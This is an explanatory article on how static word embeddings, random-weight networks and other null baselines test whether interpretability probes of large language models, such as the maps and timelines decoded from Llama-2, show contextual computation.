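# Shallow embedding models as null hypotheses for interpretability findings in large models

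## What are word embeddings, probes and null models?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of it concerns large language models (LLMs), which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. As an LLM processes an input, it computes vectors (lists of thousands of numbers) called activations, one at every layer and position in the text. Researchers often check whether a simple statistical model can predict some property of the input from the activations alone. If it can, the property is called decodable, and many researchers conclude that the LLM represents it.

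In a well-known study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of LLMs from Meta. They then fitted a linear model to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. Its estimates were good even for places not used in the fitting, and when plotted they form a recognizable map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that LLMs learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

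In the newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, the language researcher Sebastian Ruder called the finding cool but not very surprising. Ruder credited Alexander Doria with observing that much older models, such as word2vec, already encoded geographic relations, and asked for comparisons with such models.

Both sides can be right about the facts and still disagree about what the map shows. If a system that cannot process sentences gives the same result under the same analysis, the result alone is not evidence for anything that only the LLM has. If the simple system reproduces only part of the result, the rest still needs an explanation.

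### How word vectors come out of word counts

Word2vec produces static word embeddings, which give each word one vector that stays the same in every sentence. They are based on the distributional hypothesis, proposed by linguists in the 1950s, that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. The textbook chapter *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sauteed with garlic and eaten over rice, as spinach and chard are, can guess that it is a leafy green.

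*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) proposed two ways of turning this into an algorithm. The better known, skip-gram, learns vectors that predict a word's neighbours well. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) added negative sampling, a training method that takes less compute.

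Take the words "a tablespoon of apricot jam, a pinch". With a window of two words on each side, *apricot* has four neighbours: *tablespoon*, *of*, *jam* and *a*. Each makes a real pair with *apricot*. For every real pair the algorithm also draws k random words from the vocabulary, say *aardvark* and *coaxial*, and makes fake pairs from those. It scores a pair by the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up) and passes the score through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives an estimated probability that the pair is real. For a target vector w, a real neighbour c and noise words n₁ to n_k, training minimizes

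−ln σ(c·w) − ln σ(−n₁·w) − … − ln σ(−n_k·w).

All vectors start out random. Each step moves *apricot* and *jam* a little closer together and pushes *apricot* and *aardvark* a little apart, and the algorithm repeats this through the whole corpus. Nobody cares about the guessing game itself. The product is the set of vectors, and words with similar neighbours tend to end up with similar vectors because the same neighbours have been pulling on them. (Each word actually gets two vectors, one as target and one as neighbour. Users commonly add the two or keep only the first.)

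The size of the window affects what counts as similar. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment with the word *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books. Its nearest neighbours were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale, with a window of two words, and *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy* with a window of five.

### Pointwise mutual information

What skip-gram extracts from the text has a compact description. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

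PMI(w, c) = ln [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

Suppose two words each have probability 0.02 and occur together with probability 0.002. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. They occur together five times as often, so their PMI is ln(0.002/0.0004) = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. A PMI of zero means two words occur together exactly as often as they would if they were independent, and a negative PMI means they do so less often. Some authors use base-2 logarithms, which only changes the scale, so the PMI in this example would be 2.32.

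Raw counts can overstate the association between common words, and PMI corrects for this. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* gives an example using Wikipedia counts, in which *information* and *data* occur together 3,982 times and *cherry* and *pie* only 442 times. Yet the PMI (base 2) is 0.09 for the first pair and 4.38 for the second, because *information* and *data* are so common in that table that they would often occur together by chance. However, PMI gives inflated values to very rare words.

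Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that skip-gram with negative sampling is a roundabout way of computing PMI. If the vectors are long enough, and the noise words come up in proportion to their frequency, the training objective is at its best when

w·c = PMI(w, c) − ln k.

The example above shows why. With k = 1, real pairs of the two words occur at a rate of 0.002 and fake pairs at 0.0004, so a pair is real five times out of six. The dot product that gives σ = 5/6 is 1.61, which is the PMI. With k = 5, there are five times as many fake pairs, so the two rates are equal and a pair is real half the time. The dot product that gives σ = 1/2 is zero, which is 1.61 − ln 5.

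Real vectors are too short for an exact fit. A vocabulary of 200,000 words has 40 billion pairs, and a typical vector has 300 entries, so training can only find an approximation, which favours frequent pairs. A word2vec vector is therefore something like a heavily compressed row of a PMI table. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses regularities in that table to derive the shapes that such vectors form.

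*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) first builds a table of co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus, then fits word vectors so that the dot product of two words, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of their count. Pennington and colleagues motivate this with ratios. In a corpus of six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, while for *gas* the ratio is 0.085. For *water* and *fashion*, which do not separate the two, the ratio is close to one. Because logarithms turn ratios into differences, the vector for *ice* minus the vector for *steam* has a high dot product with *solid* and a low one with *gas*, which gives that direction in the space a meaning.

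A third system, fastText, learns vectors for short strings of letters and builds each word's vector by summing the vectors of its strings (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016, *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*). The strings in *where* include *whe*, *her* and *ere*. A word's vector therefore depends partly on its spelling, and even a word that never occurred in the training text gets one.

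### King, queen and the first signs of structure

The first widely noticed sign that such vectors hold structured meaning was that the word nearest to *king* − *man* + *woman* is *queen*. Mikolov and colleagues repeated this result from slightly earlier work and built a test of nearly 20,000 such questions. In their follow-up paper, *Madrid* − *Spain* + *France* was closest to *Paris*, and a two-dimensional plot showed countries and their capitals lined up in a regular pattern, although the training included no explicit information about what a capital is.

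The arithmetic works less well than its fame suggests. The search for the nearest word excludes the three words in the question, and without that rule the answer is usually one of them or a variant. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the method without this rule completes "*cherry* is to *red* as *potato* is to" with *potato*. The method does well on capitals and word endings but worse on many other relations. In one early comparison, skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, and GloVe later reached 75% overall with far more text.

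Larger models do not always do better at this. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau tried the same sums on activations from Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, and got at most about 50% accuracy on countries and capitals. Accuracy was much higher after they transformed the activations using the weights of components that copy word meanings.

Ruder's example against the map was also *Paris* − *France* + *Italy* = *Rome*. The analogy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a vector can encode "capital of" without encoding latitude, and Ruder's post goes on to ask about finer information such as coordinates. A proper comparison uses the same place names and analysis but replaces the activations with static vectors. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) did this for Gurnee and Tegmark's places.

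### From words to sentences

A static embedding provides vectors for single words, but the inputs in these studies are mostly names, sentences and stories. The usual solution, though crude, is to average the vectors of the words in each input, ignoring any that are missing from the vocabulary.

Averaging discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. It also loses much of the effect of negation. "It was good, not bad" and "it was bad, not good" contain the same words, so their averages are identical. Adding *not* to a sentence does change its average, but only slightly and in a similar way each time. Even before averaging, the word vectors don't distinguish between senses of a word. As Barenholtz notes, *sharp* has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit".

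Averaging word vectors can also fail for names. The *Boston Globe* is a newspaper, but combining the vectors for *Boston* and *globe* doesn't capture that meaning. The October 2013 word2vec paper addressed this by treating frequent phrases as single words. This made little difference for the place and person names that Barenholtz tested, where replacing the phrase vectors with averaged word vectors changed the results by at most 0.01. Averaging also cannot distinguish two towns that share a name, but a static entity vector can, because it is a fixed vector for one identified person or place.

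The average of a paragraph's word embeddings captures roughly its topic and doesn't depend on word order. A paragraph full of words like *coffin*, *widow* and *hymn* has an average close to those of other texts about funerals.

### What a transformer adds

Current LLMs are transformers, and they begin much as word2vec does. The model cuts the text into tokens and looks up a fixed vector for each. At this stage, called layer 0, *sharp* still has the same vector in every context. The model's layers, which number from about a dozen to a hundred, then revise these vectors one after another. Each layer has two main parts.

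The first is attention, which moves information between positions. In the simplified form that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, use to introduce it, the output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors up to and including that position:

aᵢ = αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + … + αᵢᵢxᵢ

Attention computes a weighted sum, as averaging word embeddings does, but its weights depend on the input instead of being fixed at one over the number of words. The layer multiplies each vector by trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the keys at positions up to i, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. Several of these attention heads run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The second part of the layer is a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. Each part adds its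 output to the vector at that position, and the next layer takes the result as its input. The model also encodes each token's position, so word order can affect the output.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the effect with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where *it* refers to the chicken. If the last word is changed to "wide", *it* refers to the road. A static embedding has the same vector for *it* in both sentences. An LLM that processes text from left to right also has the same activations at *it* in both, because the sentences are identical up to that point. The activations can differ only from the last word onward.

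This is also a reason to read a place name at its last token, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, since no earlier position has access to the whole name. Barenholtz finds that 97% of the place and person names take more than one token in Pythia, another family of LLMs, with a median of three, so the model has to combine a name's tokens across positions. This is an example of contextual computation, meaning processing whose result depends on more than each word's fixed vector.

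### Training and scoring a linear probe

The linear model in the geography case is a linear probe. To build one, a researcher runs every place name through the LLM and saves one activation per name. These become the rows of a matrix A, and the true coordinates become the rows of a matrix Y. The researcher sets some places aside as a test set and, on the rest, looks for the weights W that minimize

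‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called ridge regression. The penalty matters because an activation in Llama-2 has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, so a probe can easily memorize its training places. For the same reason, the score that matters is the one on the test set. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence describes pain, a linear classifier replaces the regression.

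The probe is linear because a powerful network trained on the activations might compute the answer itself from scattered information. In the geography case, replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear network made little difference, raising the score on world places for the largest Llama-2 model only from 0.911 to 0.926.

Those scores are values of R², the usual measure for predicted quantities. It compares the probe's squared errors with those of a lazy forecaster who always guesses the average:

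R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose three test cities lie at latitudes 10, 30 and 50, and the probe predicts 20, 30 and 40. The probe's squared errors add up to 200. Guessing the average, 30, every time would give 800. So R² = 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0. The Llama-2 probes reach 0.88 to 0.91 on world coordinates, and Barenholtz's averaged static vectors reach 0.50 to 0.59.

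For yes-or-no properties, the usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive item higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two pain sentences score 0.9 and 0.4, and two control sentences score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, whereas an R² of 0.5 means that the probe has removed half the squared error.

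Neither number shows that the LLM uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark note that good predictions on new items show that the information is linearly decodable, but not that the model uses it.

### What "null" means here

In statistics, a null hypothesis is a statement that the effect of interest is absent, precise enough to calculate what data to expect if it is true. If someone suspects a coin is biased and gets 60 heads in 100 tosses, the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in about 3% of such runs, so the result is some evidence of bias. Getting 53 heads would be hardly any evidence of bias, because a fair coin often gives that many, but it wouldn't prove that the coin is fair either.

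A null model in interpretability serves the same purpose as the fair coin. It is a system that lacks the claimed property, and researchers run the same analysis on it to see what result they get. The right choice depends on the claim. A static embedding performs no contextual computation over the input, and a random-weights network (the same architecture with untrained parameters) has learned nothing. The null model's score on the same items is the baseline, and the quantity of interest is how far the LLM's score exceeds it, called the excess over baseline. Unlike the fair coin, a null model does not by itself give a probability.

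The word "null" can mislead when applied to static embeddings because, unlike a fair coin, GloVe is a trained model that has compressed the statistics of billions of words. When a probe reads latitude from GloVe vectors, it finds real information about latitude, which comes from the words that appear near place names. This doesn't make the LLM's map an illusion, but it does mean that a successful probe isn't enough to show that the network worked out the information in context.

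Barenholtz therefore treats the static result as a lower bound on what word associations can support. The bound is low because the GloVe vectors in that comparison come from only 6 billion tokens of text and have 300 entries. Llama-2 trained on about 2 trillion tokens, over three hundred times as many, and even its smallest version has activations with 4,096 entries. An LLM could beat GloVe by a wide margin just by encoding more word associations, so the gap between their scores doesn't show how much contextual computation contributes.

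## What does each kind of baseline rule out?

The claim that an LLM works out a city's location means that it combines the words of the input to get the answer, and that it can do so because of its training. If both are true and the model then uses the result, the process is a learned computation.

Static embeddings such as GloVe are trained but compute nothing over the input, so if they match an LLM on some property, the result doesn't require contextual computation. A random-weights network mixes information between positions but has learned nothing, so if it matches the LLM, the result doesn't require training.

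An LLM that beats both averaged word vectors and a fully random network has not necessarily learned how to process context. A hybrid that feeds trained word vectors into random layers can beat averaged word vectors where word order matters, because even random layers respond to order. It can also beat a fully random network where word meaning matters. Since the hybrid has learned nothing about processing context, it is a stricter null model than either baseline alone, and several of the early probing studies used it.

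The table lists the common baselines.

| Baseline | Keeps | Removes | What a higher score for the LLM shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations, the probe and the set of labels | The link between each item and its label | The activations have some relation to the property |
| Random-weights network | The architecture, the tokens and their order | Everything learned (or everything except the word vectors) | Training added something |
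| Layer-0 | The LLM's own token vectors | Attention and all later processing | The layers added something |
| Bag of words | Which words occur in each text | Word order and all knowledge from other texts | The result takes more than the words of the labelled texts |
| Averaged static vectors | Word associations from a large corpus | Word order and interactions between words | The LLM has more than an average of those associations |
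| Static entity vectors | The associations of one identified person or place | The step from a name to its bearer | The LLM has more than those associations, even with the identity given |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and early learning | Later learning | Later training added something |

### Shuffled labels

The easiest baseline to run keeps the real activations but randomly shuffles the labels among the items. The researcher retrains the probe on the shuffled labels and repeats this many times. If the real labels score no better than the shuffled ones, the probe's success was luck. But shuffled labels nearly always give an R² of about zero or an AUC of about 0.5 on held-out items, so this baseline is easy to beat.

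Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) argue in *PHYSSAE* that a shuffled baseline is a very weak test for some properties. They studied physics-informed neural networks, small networks that learn to solve a differential equation by giving the solution at any point in space and time. They tested whether the hidden layers represent quantities from the equation, such as how steep the solution is. These quantities vary smoothly from point to point, and so do the activations of almost any network, trained or not. Shuffling a quantity across the points destroys its smoothness, so the real quantity scores higher than the shuffled versions even if the network has learned no physics. Every quantity in the study passed with a Z score above 5, meaning its score exceeded the average shuffled score by more than five standard deviations.

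Patil and colleagues instead compared each network with 5 untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the comparison networks' scores. Some results far exceeded this threshold. In a network trained on the Burgers equation, which describes a simple kind of fluid flow, a linear probe recovered one term of the equation with an R² of 0.66, while the threshold was 0.08.

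Place names have a similar problem. A shuffled baseline might give Lyon the coordinates of Lima, so any vectors that put French towns close together, including GloVe's, will beat it.

One remedy is to shuffle labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position, which left that shortcut available to the control probes too. All 50 main probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one LLM and 0.26 for another. For places, the equivalent would be to shuffle coordinates within each country.

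### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, whatever the activations contain. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task. The main real task is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, to every word in a sentence. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help here, so the probe can only recognize each word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

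They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running state. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did no better on real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, the usual method for restraining such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

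Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer scored slightly lower than its first on real tags (96.6% against 97.2%) but was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). An untrained LSTM running on ELMo's word vectors was nearly as accurate as the second layer (96.3%) but much less selective (20.6). Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the untrained network get their accuracy largely by recognizing words, and that words are harder to recognize from ELMo's second layer.

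*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. In real text, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always gets the same tag, and the ideal solver only memorizes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. It scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. This is probably because random tags depend on word identity, which the model's representations contain, so the control score measures the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to accuracy, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits that describe the probe. A probe that has to memorize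 a lot then scores worse.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes and takes high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That may be so, but GloVe vectors would also show high selectivity. If the control task gives every place name random coordinates, no probe can predict them for names it has never seen. The control score is then about zero, and selectivity equals the probe's ordinary score. Selectivity helps to show whether that score comes from the probe's own learning, but not whether the information came from context or from fixed word vectors.

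### Networks with random weights

Random networks became a common baseline in 2018, when researchers were comparing ways to turn a sentence into one vector. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, and tested both trained encoders and several null models on them. Their untrained encoders had random weights but took trained fastText vectors as input, so they were hybrids of the kind described above.

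The table gives percent accuracy on six of the tasks. The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, tested with random weights and again after training to translate English into French. "Word counts" is a classifier that uses how often each word occurs, with rarer words weighted more heavily.

| Task | Always guessing one answer | Word counts | Averaged fastText | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
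| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Top-level sentence structure | 5.0 | 41.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Were two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.0 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Was a noun or verb replaced? | 50.0 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs? | 0.5 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

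On tense, averaged word vectors do as well as the trained encoder, so the encoder's 89.5% doesn't by itself show grammatical knowledge. On swapped words, the trained encoder beats averaged vectors by 23 points, which shows contextual computation, but the untrained encoder already beats them by 20. Sentence structure gives the clearest evidence of learning among these tasks, because the trained encoder beats the untrained one by 10 points.

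The replaced-word task gives the oddest result. It includes sentences such as "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had *ploy*. Scoring 73% seems to require a sense of what is plausible, yet training contributed nothing to the score. Conneau and colleagues could not fully explain the untrained encoder's performance. They suspected some bias in the architecture, and noted that the encoder labelled 83% of sentences as altered in a sample where about half were. Whatever the mechanism, the trained encoder's score is no evidence that it learned to judge plausibility.

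Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, randomized all the weights of an LSTM, including the word vectors. They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, a finer set of 1,327 labels that describe how each word combines with its neighbours. When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM came within 3 points of the best language model on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags.

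When the probe was trained on only 1% of the data, its part-of-speech accuracy was still 94.8% on the first layer of the best language model, but fell to 74.5% on the first layer of the untrained network. Giving every word its most frequent tag was 81.8% accurate.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that random layers preserve the identities of nearby words, so that a probe with plenty of data can memorize which combinations of words go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activation at a given position. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. This fits the last row of the table above, where the words are far easier to recover from the untrained encoder than from the translation encoder. A random network thus preserves most of the information in its input in scrambled form, and how well a probe performs on it depends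 on how much data the probe has to learn to unscramble it.

### Syntax trees and the layer-0 baseline

The trained models won clearly in Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. The target was the whole dependency tree of a sentence, in which every word hangs from the word it depends on. In "the dog chased the cat", *dog* and *cat* hang from *chased*, and each *the* hangs from its noun, so the two *the*s are four links apart. The probe learns a single matrix B for all sentences, such that the squared distance

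‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

between the activations of words i and j is close to the number of links between them. Joining up the words with the smallest predicted distances gives a tree, and the score is the share of links that match the real one.

Linking each word to the next, without a model, got 48.9% of links right. ELMo's layer 0 got only 26.8% because its vectors don't encode word position. Averaging those vectors, with more weight on nearby words, raised the score to 51.7%. A random LSTM over the same vectors reached 59.8%, mostly by linking adjacent words, with a few simple deviations. ELMo's first trained layer scored 77.0%, and the transformer BERT-large scored 82.5%.

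The random LSTM and ELMo's first layer share the same input vectors, so comparing them separates the effect of training from that of randomly mixing context. Of the 50 points between ELMo's layer 0 and its first layer, random mixing accounts for 33 and training for 17. With layer 0 as the only baseline, all 50 points would have been credited to the trained network.

Unlike GloVe vectors, an LLM's layer-0 vectors are trained with its later layers on the same text and have the same length, so differences in corpus or vector size can't explain the gap between this baseline and the later layers. But the researcher has to choose which of a name's tokens to read, and the last one may be a meaningless fragment. When Barenholtz predicted historical figures' year of death from layer-0 vectors in Llama-2-7B, R² was 0.31 using only the name's last token and 0.52 using the average of all its tokens.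 A researcher who used only the last token would have mistaken much of that difference for processing by the later layers.

### Words, entities and checkpoints

A bag-of-words classifier learns only from the labelled texts, while averaged static vectors also carry associations learned from a large corpus. This difference matters in the tense task, where Conneau and colleagues made sure that no verb form they asked about occurred in both the training and test sentences. Word counts still reached 77.7%, because the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences, so the classifier could infer it from the other verbs. Averaged vectors reached 89.1% because they work for unfamiliar verbs too. If *strolled* never occurs in the training sentences, its vector still resembles those of other past-tense verbs.

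A bag of words is nearly useless for place names, since most names in the test set contain words the classifier has never seen, so beating it would show very little. It is a stronger baseline for longer texts, where a few informative words may be enough to classify them.

A static entity vector goes further than either, because it already specifies which entity a name refers to. By contrast, an LLM that reads only "Paris" has to work out whether the name refers to the French capital or the town in Texas. Barenholtz used entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which trains a vector for each Wikipedia article to predict the words around links to that article and the articles it links with. If the entity vector performs as well as the LLM, fixed associations are enough once the entity is known. The LLM may still need contextual computation to get from the name to the right entity.

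Partly trained checkpoints are copies of a network saved during training. They help to show when a property appears, and whether it appears along with the ability it supposedly explains. Conneau and colleagues probed their translation encoders after each pass through the training data. On most tasks, accuracy levelled off early, although the translations kept improving. Accuracy fell on sentence length, hardly changed on the replaced-word task, and kept rising only on identifying which word a sentence contained. An early checkpoint can therefore match the final network on a property that training did produce, because the network had already learned it by then. A match with a random network is much stronger evidence that training contributed nothing.

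### The dead salmon and its test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the photographs because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the dead salmon demonstration with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. It averaged the network's activations over each of 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. Many combinations of layer and direction were nominally significant at the 5% level. With 240 such tests, for example, chance alone would produce about 12. A correction for multiple tests should remove these. But a simple probe on the same network also predicted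 sentiment better than chance, which is harder to deal with because random layers pass on information about the input words.

The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. The researcher builds B random networks, puts each through the same analysis and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1).

The extra 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come top with probability 1/(B + 1). If B = 20 and no null score is as high as the trained network's, p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With B = 100, the smallest possible p is about 0.01.

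In a test with 100 random networks and 1,000 sentences, every layer of the real BERT beat random guessing on sentiment by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. The gap between BERT and the random networks grew in the later layers, and with so few sentences, the test could have missed a real difference. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks.

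A small p-value doesn't imply a large excess. Suppose 20 random networks have R² scores between 0.496 and 0.504, averaging 0.500, and the trained network scores 0.510. None of the 20 scores that high, so p ≈ 0.048, but the trained network exceeds their average by only 0.01. Suppose instead that the 20 scores range from 0.10 to 0.70, averaging 0.40, and the trained network scores 0.69. One random network does better, so p = 2/21 ≈ 0.095, although the excess is 0.29. The p-value depends on how much the random networks differ from one another, and they often differ very little.

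This happened with real data when *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested a small Pythia model on Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of places. The null networks kept the trained word vectors and had random layers on top. Layer 0 predicted coordinates with an R² of about 0.45, and the last random layer with about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the difference in the final layers had a Z score of about 25, so it is almost certainly real. Most of the readable geographic information was already in the word vectors.

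GloVe is a single fixed set of vectors, so it doesn't provide a spread of null scores. The uncertainty in a comparison with GloVe comes from the choice of test items. Barenholtz estimates it by repeatedly resampling whole countries or centuries from the test set. Resampling individual places would understate the uncertainty, because places in the same country tend to have similar errors.

### Two ways to measure the excess

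Subtracting the baseline's score from the LLM's is a poor measure of the excess if the two contain different information. Suppose that 90 of 100 words have a part of speech that can be determined from the word alone, and the other 10 depend on context. A static embedding gets the 90 right. An activation that encodes only the context-dependent cases might let a probe get those 10 right and guess 30 of the others correctly, for a total of 40. The difference is −50, even though the activation contains exactly the information that the embedding lacks.

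Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed, avoids this by giving the probe both vectors at once. If B is the baseline vector, φ(X) is the activation and Perf is a probe's score, then the excess is

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The brackets mean the two vectors are joined end to end, and the zeros take the place of the activation. If the combined probe in the example gets 98 words right, the excess is 98 − 90 = 8.

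Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit the two layers of ELMo, with layer 0 as the baseline. They measured performance as the reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about a word's tag. With plain subtraction, the first layer added 0.20 bits about parts of speech and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the second layer's apparent loss was information that layer 0 already had. They found a similar pattern in RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Its deeper layers seemed to lose information about parts of speech, but the information that came from context persisted into much deeper layers. For sentiment and for names of people and places, the correction did not change the pattern across layers.

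The choice of method makes little difference for coordinates either. When Barenholtz appended static vectors to the LLMs' activations, R² rose by at most 0.01, so the activations already contained nearly everything a linear probe could use from the static vectors. In such cases, simple subtraction is good enough. Neither method rules out the possibility that an LLM just holds more word associations than GloVe, although using the model's own layer 0 as the baseline helps somewhat.

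Residualizing works in the opposite direction. Instead of giving the static vectors to the probe, the researcher removes their contribution from the activations. If S is the matrix of static vectors and A the matrix of activations, a ridge regression finds the weights M for which SM comes closest to A on the training items. The activations then split into two parts:

A = SM + (A − SM).

Linear regression on the static vectors splits the large model's activations into the part those vectors predict and a residual. A new probe trained on the residual shows how much of a property, such as latitude, is still readable. The regression doesn't use the property's values, so it can't single out that property for removal.

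Removing any part of an activation might lower a probe's score, so Barenholtz adds two controls. One removes random directions that account for the same share of the activations' variance. The other repeats the procedure with the static vectors assigned to the wrong items. If only the real removal lowers the score, the loss comes from information that the LLM and the static vectors share. The next section describes this result for places and dates.

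An LLM's activations and static word vectors can contain the same information even if the LLM didn't get it from word associations. Suppose one entry of an activation is a place's exact latitude, which the LLM computed by some elaborate process, and static vectors predict latitude with an R² of 0.5. Residualizing removes the half of that entry's variance that the static vectors predict, so a probe on the residual gets an R² of 0.5 instead of 1. The drop shows that word associations could have supplied half of the variance, but it doesn't show that the LLM used them.

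### Matching dimension, items and layers

An LLM's activations are much longer than GloVe's vectors, which gives a probe trained on them an advantage. To remove this advantage, Barenholtz compressed Llama-2-7B's activations to their first 300 principal components, the directions along which they vary most. R² fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for year of death, so vector length explains little of Llama's lead over GloVe.

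Both systems also need to be tested on the same items. Static embeddings lack vectors for some names, and those names tend to be hard for every system. Wikipedia2Vec has entity vectors for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures. On latitude, Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 for places with an entity vector and 0.70 for places without one, while averaged GloVe vectors scored 0.48 and 0.34. Comparing the entity vectors' score on the items they cover with an LLM's score on the full set would therefore favor the entity vectors. Zhang and Bowman's results are a reason to match the number of labelled examples too, and to repeat the comparison with fewer examples.

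Choosing the best layer can favour the LLM. An LLM may have dozens of layers to choose from, while static embeddings have none, and the best of dozens of noisy scores will be too high on average. Barenholtz sets aside a fifth of the training items, picks the layer that scores best on them, then scores that layer on the test set. A random network has as many layers as the trained one, so its layer should be chosen the same way.

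## Does decoding coordinates and dates show an internal map or timeline?

Gurnee and Tegmark's world map was one of six tests. The other five used places in the United States, places in New York City, historical figures, songs, films and books released since 1950, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. The probe predicted coordinates for the places and a date for everything else. The table gives its R² on test items, using activations from 60% of the way through each model.

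| Dataset | Items | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

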